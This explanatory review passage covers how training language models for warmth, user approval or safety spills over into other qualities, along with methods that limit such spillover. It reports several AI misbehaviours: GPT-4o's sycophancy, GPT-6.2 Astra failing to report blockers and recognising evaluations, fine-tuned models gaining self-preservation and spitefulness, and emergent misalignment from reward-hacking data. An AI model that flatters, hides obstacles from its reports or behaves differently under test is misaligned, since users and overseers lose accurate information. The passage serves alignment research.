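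GPT-4o was supposed to keep the facts the same, but the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If 3% of the rewrites had softened a correction, a random sample of 50 would have included none of them about a fifth of the time. A few softened corrections might be enough to teach a model to soften others.

If the rewrites did preserve the facts, warmth did not vary with accuracy in the training examples, and the models must have learned to connect the two somewhere else. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two sources. Kindness and honesty conflict in many conversations between people, and human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. The experiment does not distinguish between them.

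The analysis includes only one warm version of each model. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain why all five models got worse, but it could affect their ranking. The researchers also used only supervised fine-tuning and prompting, and don't claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect. A large company, for example, might train with rewards for both warmth and accuracy.

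It is also unclear how often the problem would arise in practice. Messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a wrong belief may be rare. But the training conversations were ordinary, and a company building a companion chatbot might use much more emotional examples. These are strong results about a common and inexpensive way of making 2024 models warmer, but they don't establish that warmth and accuracy have to conflict.

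### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the day after that.

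OpenAI trains its chatbots with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. It decides how much weight to give each one. The company's account combines facts about the update with guesses about why it went wrong:

| What OpenAI reports as fact | What OpenAI suspects |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. | These ratings probably favoured agreeable answers and amplified the problem. |
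| It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. | Together, the changes weakened the primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. |
| Each change had looked beneficial by itself. | Each may have contributed once they were combined. |

The covariance law can illustrate the suspected mechanism. Suppose flattery has a covariance of −0.10 with the primary reward and +0.25 with users' ratings. Training on the primary reward alone makes flattery less common. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.5, the total covariance is −0.10 + 0.125, or +0.025, and flattery starts to increase. The primary reward still penalises flattery as much as before, but the new reward outweighs it.

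These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights. It also doesn't describe retraining the model without the ratings, which would be the obvious way to test their effect. The explanation is plausible, but it's the company's early assessment.

The failure of the tests is better documented. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had not been asked specifically about sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model, and OpenAI decided this outweighed the testers' doubts.

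Those A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judged them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the reward also used. A model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would therefore tend to do well on them. A/B tests can't show whether a response deserved the approval users gave it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

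### What people reward in a conversation

OpenAI could only suspect that users' ratings favour agreeable answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a blind experiment with 530 people in 52 countries. All of them had rated chatbot responses two years earlier for PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people. The researchers used that dataset to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. The pooled model learned from everyone's preferences. The personalised model also learned ten vectors for each person, which were added before that person's prompts.

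Participants talked to both models, the original Llama, and a Llama with a description of them in its prompt. They saw all four side by side without knowing which was which.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
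| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Participants preferred the fine-tuned models, but adapting a model to the individual participant raised its rating by only about 1.5 points. Most of the gain came from training on other people's preferences as well as the participant's own.

GPT-5.4 then scored the models' responses for four traits. The middle column of the next table compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two. The last column shows how much a participant's rating rose with each extra point of a trait, with the other traits and response length held constant.

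| Trait (1–10 scale) | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. Sycophancy here means agreeing too much, giving unearned flattery and avoiding disagreement. This definition is broader than the one in the warmth study, which concerned only wrong answers.

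Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of which changes people were rewarding. Greater specificity is associated with about 2.2 extra rating points, sycophancy with 1.1 and relationship-seeking with 0.7. More than half of the total comes from responses being more concrete and better tailored to the question, which most users would want anyway. These figures are correlations, and a trait that nobody scored could explain some of them. The comparison also groups both fine-tuned models together, so it describes preference fine-tuning in general and doesn't show that personalisation made a model more sycophantic than pooled training did.

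Length explained a good deal of the preference. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a response being chosen. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the model with a description in its prompt. They wrote more even though the PRISM responses came from models instructed to stay under 50 words, which should have limited how much longer the preferred answers could be.

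When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the fine-tuned models' advantages shrank substantially. The personalised model kept a significant advantage on all three measures of preference, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. As a rough estimate from the averages, an extra 49 characters would multiply the odds of being a person's first choice by $1.57^{0.49}$, or about 1.25. The actual odds were 1.46 times the original model's for the personalised model and 1.31 times for the pooled one. On a logarithmic scale, length would account for nearly 60% of the personalised model's advantage and about 80% of the pooled model's. This estimate counts any benefit from extra information as an effect of length.

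The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, and the simulations ranked the four models correctly overall. But the same models scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy with simulated users than with people, a difference nearly as large as the effect of fine-tuning. The simulated users were also more flattering and less natural than people, and they talked about different subjects. Someone who measures spillover with simulated users could therefore choose the right model and still misjudge how it behaves.

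Repeated scoring by GPT-5.4 gave very similar results, but a halo effect could still have caused its score for one trait to influence its scores for others. The study also did not measure factual accuracy or long-term effects on users, so it doesn't show how much harm the extra sycophancy did.

### Changing the raters, the scale and the handling of disagreement

PRISM-X found that pooling the preferences of very different people did surprisingly little harm. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when developers instead choose among groups of raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, all to prompts about gender. The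 responses came from a model without safety training, so many were likely to be offensive.

Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses on each dimension. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Of the responses rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated as toxic.

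The researchers fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. GPT-4o mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points, lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

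These results depend on how GPT-4o mini scores emotional awareness. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users, even though GPT-4o mini gives it a lower score. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standards may also differ from those of the group that supplied the ratings. To find out whether each model suits its own raters, the same groups would have to rate the trained models.

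The format of the ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group. The next table shows how much toxicity fell when the researchers processed the same people's toxicity ratings in different ways.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, on a 5-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to 3 points | −0.225 |
| Every rating except neutral ones, reduced to yes or no | −0.198 |
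| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Part of the pattern could come from the amount of data, because converting the ratings to yes or no left out the neutral ones, and few responses had full agreement. The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for why averaging lowered toxicity by 0.071 more than majority votes did, since both methods reduce several ratings of a response to one. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 4 for toxicity, the majority's rating is 1, but the rounded average is 2, which partly reflects that one person found the response offensive. The advantage of averaging is decent evidence that disagreement contains useful information, at least about toxicity.

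Ali and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters affected only the intended dimension. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. But this comparison can't detect spillover that is the same for both groups, and another of their experiments found exactly that kind of spillover:

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
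|---|---|---|
| DPO on toxicity ratings | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO on emotional awareness ratings | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO on both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO on both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

Training against toxicity raised emotional awareness almost as much as training for emotional awareness did. Training for emotional awareness reduced toxicity 60% as much as training against toxicity did. This spillover was welcome, and it makes sense that a less insulting response also seems more considerate, but a halo effect in the judge could have exaggerated the spillover.

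Training on both sets of ratings worked worse than training on the toxicity ratings alone. It reduced toxicity less and produced no significant extra gain in emotional awareness. A developer who wanted both qualities would have done better to train only for lower toxicity, but would have had to measure both to find this out. GRPO did much worse than DPO, but the comparison used a single dataset, which the two methods needed in different formats, so it is weak evidence about which algorithm is better in general.

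### GPT-6.2 Astra, one test at a time

By 2026, OpenAI was publishing the results of many separate tests of its models' behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about code and behaves properly in realistic work environments, and of how it deals with a broken search tool. When GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, readers could compare the two models on particular behaviours.

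OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra and its cheaper companion, Sol, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". Most of the alignment scores barely changed, so an average over all the tests would have hidden both the improvement and the decline.

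The distinction matters to someone who gives the model a long task. A model that stays within its permissions but doesn't report that a file is missing is safer in one way and less reliable in another. The user might respond differently to an omission than to a breach of permissions. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so Codex users have some protection without further training.

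Unlike the warm and cold models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are not copies that differ in one known training signal, so comparing their scores can't show whether a particular reward caused the omissions. The comparison also can't show whether the changes in workplace behaviour and reporting had the same cause or came from different parts of training.

Separate scores also revealed other changes. According to the system card highlights quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after it saw a decline in their resistance to jailbreaks. The highlights also report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score can stay the same while its behaviour with users gets worse. Mowshowitz therefore reads the similar alignment scores as a sign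 that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores don't establish that, but they are weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than they would be for a model that couldn't recognise a test.

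## Which training methods keep other dimensions in place?

The tests described so far detect spillover after training has caused it. Developers can also try to prevent it by changing the training objective, the data or the model's activations. Most of these methods protect only qualities that someone has named in advance:

| Method | What it changes | What developers have to name |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | The objective | A dimension with its own score and limit |
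| MORA | The training prompts | At least two dimensions, each with an automatic judge |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction in the training prompts | A trait that an instruction can bring out |
| Preventative steering | Activations during training | A trait with a measurable direction |
| Concept removal | Activations during training | The concept to remove |
| KL penalty | The objective | Nothing |

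### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in warmth can offset any loss of accuracy. Constrained training replaces the weight on accuracy with a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to make a chatbot more helpful while reducing harmful answers.

Their raters labelled each response as harmful or harmless, then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69% of judgements about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, $r$. The harm rankings and labels trained a cost model, $c$, by minimising

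$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(c_1 - c_2) + \log\sigma(z_1 c_1) + \log\sigma(z_2 c_2)\big]$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of the response that raters ranked as more harmful, $c_2$ is the cost of the other, and each $z$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so without these terms a limit on the cost would be largely arbitrary.

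Reinforcement learning then maximises helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost within a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

To enforce the limit, the method trains the model on $r - \lambda c$ and keeps adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar c - \tau)$$

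where $\bar c$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the speed. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the average cost is 0.5 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 1.02. Once the cost drops below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

In the rice example, the same method could hold accuracy in place. Suppose each false answer counts as 1 and the limit is 0.25, the model's starting rate of false answers. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier settles at about 0.55.

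| Training | Warmth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Warmth alone | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Warmth, with a limit on false answers | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Keeping accuracy steady lowers warmth by 0.05. If the KL penalty were half as strong, the right multiplier would be 0.43, so a developer who fixed the multiplier in advance would have to guess its value accurately.

Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful responses by Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 chatbot, from 53.1% to 2.5%. People also found the model more helpful. Its Elo ratings from human comparisons rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer it to the starting model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Some of the safety improvement probably came from new prompts that the researchers wrote between rounds to expose weaknesses.

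Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the multiplier. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed safety for helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4.

A limit on average cost still allows individual harmful answers. A model could average zero even if half its answers were harmful, as long as the costs of the other half were equally far below zero. Dai and colleagues tightened the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to their method. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025)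 replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that take images.

An adjustable multiplier can also fail in practice. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tested nine methods, including one with such a multiplier. With that method, Qwen2.5-1.5B still lost accuracy while its answers became shorter and clearer. COVER adjusts its weights using covariances instead of average scores.

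### MORA: prompts that leave room for both qualities

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the conflict between dimensions often comes from the prompts. If a user asks only for help with a crime, the model has little chance of being both safe and helpful. Over 30% of the responses they sampled to such prompts got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses to each prompt instead of 16 didn't help.

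Their method, MORA, rewrites the prompts:

1. Find harmful requests to which the model's answers average less than 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness.
2. Have a language model merge each one with an unrelated, harmless question, in four different ways.
3. Sample eight answers to each merged prompt. One automatic judge decides whether each answer is safe, and another scores its quality.
4. Discard any prompt whose answers are all safe or all unsafe.
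5. Keep the version with the largest gap in quality score between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and use those two answers as a preference pair for DPO.

One merged prompt combines a request for help getting a legally parked car towed with a question about which thinking errors cognitive behavioural therapy deals with. The best response refuses the request and answers the question. A blanket refusal would be just as safe but much less helpful, so training on the pairs teaches the model to refuse only what it has to.

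Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these examples. The table shows results for a Llama 3 model. Harmlessness is the share of safe responses to plainly harmful requests, and helpfulness is a win rate, with the starting model at 50%.

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
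| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| MORA, harmlessness then helpfulness | 99.3% | 73.2% |
| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| MORA, helpfulness then harmlessness | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| DPO, both together | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MORA, both together | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA made the model much safer in every case, but its effect on helpfulness depended on the order of training. With safety training first, the final model was 4 points less helpful than one trained for helpfulness alone. With safety training second, helpfulness fell by 13 points, almost as much as the 15 points lost with ordinary DPO. In another experiment, the researchers added up to 5,000 of the new examples to the ordinary safety data instead of replacing it. Helpfulness then reached 73% even with safety training second, which suggests that the data mixture matters too.

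The rewritten prompts probably explain much of this result. Models trained on preference pairs built in a similar way from the original prompts were at least 97.5% harmless, but their helpfulness was only 34% to 54%. These models used a different helpfulness dataset, so the comparison isn't exact. The tests also included no innocent requests that look dangerous, and the judge that scored harmlessness had also labelled the training pairs.

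MORA hasn't been tested on warmth, but the same reasoning suggests using prompts from people who are both upset and mistaken. The rice question is close to such a prompt, since a good answer has to be kind about the user's embarrassment and correct about the rice.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the training answers contain an unwanted trait, and rewriting them all would be impractical. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) leave the answers unchanged and add an explicit request for the trait to the training prompts, then remove that request when they test the model.

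In the simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts instead said that the model always used capitals, it later often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

The researchers' explanation is that the instruction makes a trait less surprising. A small calculation shows how this could leave less for training to change. In supervised fine-tuning, the pressure to raise a token's score (its value before the model converts scores to probabilities) is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01, the pressure is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the pressure falls to 0.05. The capitals are still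 unexpected, so the model keeps learning them.

Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues induced this misalignment in GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning on insecure code, on answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded, and on unpopular tastes in art. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. They scored about the same on two knowledge benchmarks as models given ordinary fine-tuning.

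Performance on the target dimension can still drop. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 75% of the time under one test prompt but only 35% under another. As an inoculation instruction, "You are evil" worked much less well than "You are malicious", and an instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no effect.

Developers can compare instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one brings out the trait in the original model. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four tasks between this strength and how well the instruction later inoculated against the trait. Inoculation is therefore unreliable for traits that no instruction can bring out, such as hate speech from a model that refuses to write it.

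Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production system. *Inoculation Adapters* also warns that asking for bad behaviour during reinforcement learning can lead the model to try more of it.

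The biggest weakness of inoculation is that the trait may remain and reappear under some prompts. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" brought back some misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset that leads models to adopt Hitler's persona. With no system prompt, the persona disappeared in nine of ten runs. On one evaluation, however, some system prompts brought it out almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. A second inoculation prompt gave quite different results, so this shows only that the persona can return, not how often it does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which inoculates at an earlier stage of training, found that misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the test prompt resembled the training instruction.

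*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of prompts that bring the trait back. It adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get other system prompts, including some that tell the model not to show the trait. The model can then learn to show the trait only when given the exact instruction.

### Steering during training

Preventative steering uses the same idea but acts on the model's activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with persona vectors, steering directions for character traits. Developers add the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning, as in ordinary activation steering, and remove it afterwards (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*).

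Steering towards an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Suppose the training answers would be most likely if the model's activations moved 5 units in the direction of flattery. If steering adds those 5 units, training doesn't have to change the parameters to produce them, and the flattery disappears when the steering vector is removed. If steering subtracts 5 units instead, training has to change the parameters enough to add 10.

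An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fits this account. Steering away from the unwanted persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering in a random direction lowered it. They ran each condition only once, on a 7-billion-parameter model.

In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, preventative steering was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment from supervised fine-tuning, and the models' answers stayed coherent. But the models also learned less of the narrow behaviour in the data. In reinforcement learning, steering towards an evil persona could stop the model from learning its task at all, probably because the model learns from responses it writes itself, and steering distorts them.

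### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes the unwanted direction instead of adding to it. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, the method replaces each activation with

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

If the first coordinate of an activation represents flattery, removing flattery changes (3, 4) to (0, 4). The model then can't use flattery to fit the training answers, so it has to learn them in some other way. Removing length from a reward model has a similar purpose, but it changes the score rather than the chatbot's activations.

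The timing of the removal can make a large difference. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a behaviour that a model had learned from training text warning against it. Switching off four related features while the model wrote left the behaviour at 88%. Switching them off during further fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with only a modest loss of programming ability. This method differs from the other method called CAFT, so the result is only indirect evidence for removing whole concepts.

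### Comparing the methods

Riché and colleagues compared these methods on nine tasks and several model families. Each task's training examples combined a wanted trait, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods. CAFT did worse than those two on average, and a KL penalty did worst.

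The ranking changed on three tasks where no instruction could make the model show the unwanted trait. On these tasks, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, CAFT was slightly better, and preventative steering worked in two of the three.

The researchers designed the inoculation adapter for such cases. They train a small set of added parameters to produce the unwanted trait, then keep it attached and frozen while a second set learns from the real training data. After training, they discard the first set. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly and left fewer prompts that could bring them back, but it retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. A more flexible version retained about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning, but it suppressed unwanted traits less and left more of these prompts. The confidence intervals were wide, so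 it's unclear how much better any version is than the older methods.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best results by mixing selected ordinary answers into the fine-tuning data. They chose answers to which several deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. This prevented most emergent misalignment without stopping the model from learning its task. Randomly chosen examples protected less and made the model's answers less coherent. C3PO also uses examples to show the model what should stay the same, by mixing in the model's original answers to unrelated prompts.

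### Protecting dimensions that nobody has named

A developer can limit, inoculate against or remove a quality only after thinking of it. The results of Hunter and colleagues suggest that the qualities that need attention are often hard to predict. Fine-tuning for deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties, raised self-preservation by 0.57 standard deviations, and fine-tuning for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Few people would have listed either as a risk. Testing the target trait with a system prompt before fine-tuning would give a developer a better list of risks.

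*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies the unwanted direction from the changes fine-tuning makes to the parameters, so nobody has to label the concept. Its method then prevents training from strengthening the spurious correlation but leaves the concept available to the model.

A KL penalty needs no list of dimensions because it limits every change in the model's output distribution. But it can't target particular dimensions, because it depends only on the probabilities of the responses, not their content. In the rice example, A and B start out equally likely, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from D to A incurs the same penalty as moving them from D to B. The first change lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.65, and the second leaves it unchanged.

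The covariance law leads to the same conclusion. For small steps, changing $\beta$ scales the changes in the target score $s$ and in dimension $m$ by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same:

$$\frac{\text{change in } s_m}{\text{change in } s} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(s_m, s)}{\text{Var}(s)}$$

For warmth and accuracy in the rice example, the ratio is −0.125/0.25, or −0.5, so each point of warmth costs half a point of accuracy:

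| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Change in warmth | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.23 | −0.12 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +0.06 | −0.03 |

A stronger penalty protects accuracy here only by making the model less warm.

Experiments on real models show the same trade-off. Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty was quite effective against emergent misalignment, but the model then did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers unlike its usual ones. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that a KL penalty prevented unwanted changes in persona but caused some loss of ability. Inoculation prompting reduced those changes less but caused no visible loss of ability.

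These results need not conflict with Riché and colleagues' comparison, in which the KL penalty came last, because the two teams set different tasks. Kaczér and colleagues wanted to keep a narrow behaviour narrow, which a penalty on all change helps with. Riché and colleagues wanted one trait to spread to new prompts and another not to. They applied the penalty on neutral prompts, where it held back both traits. A developer who wants a chatbot to be warmer everywhere but no less accurate has the second kind of task.

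The protection may also disappear once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which misalignment spread after only a little further training without the penalty.
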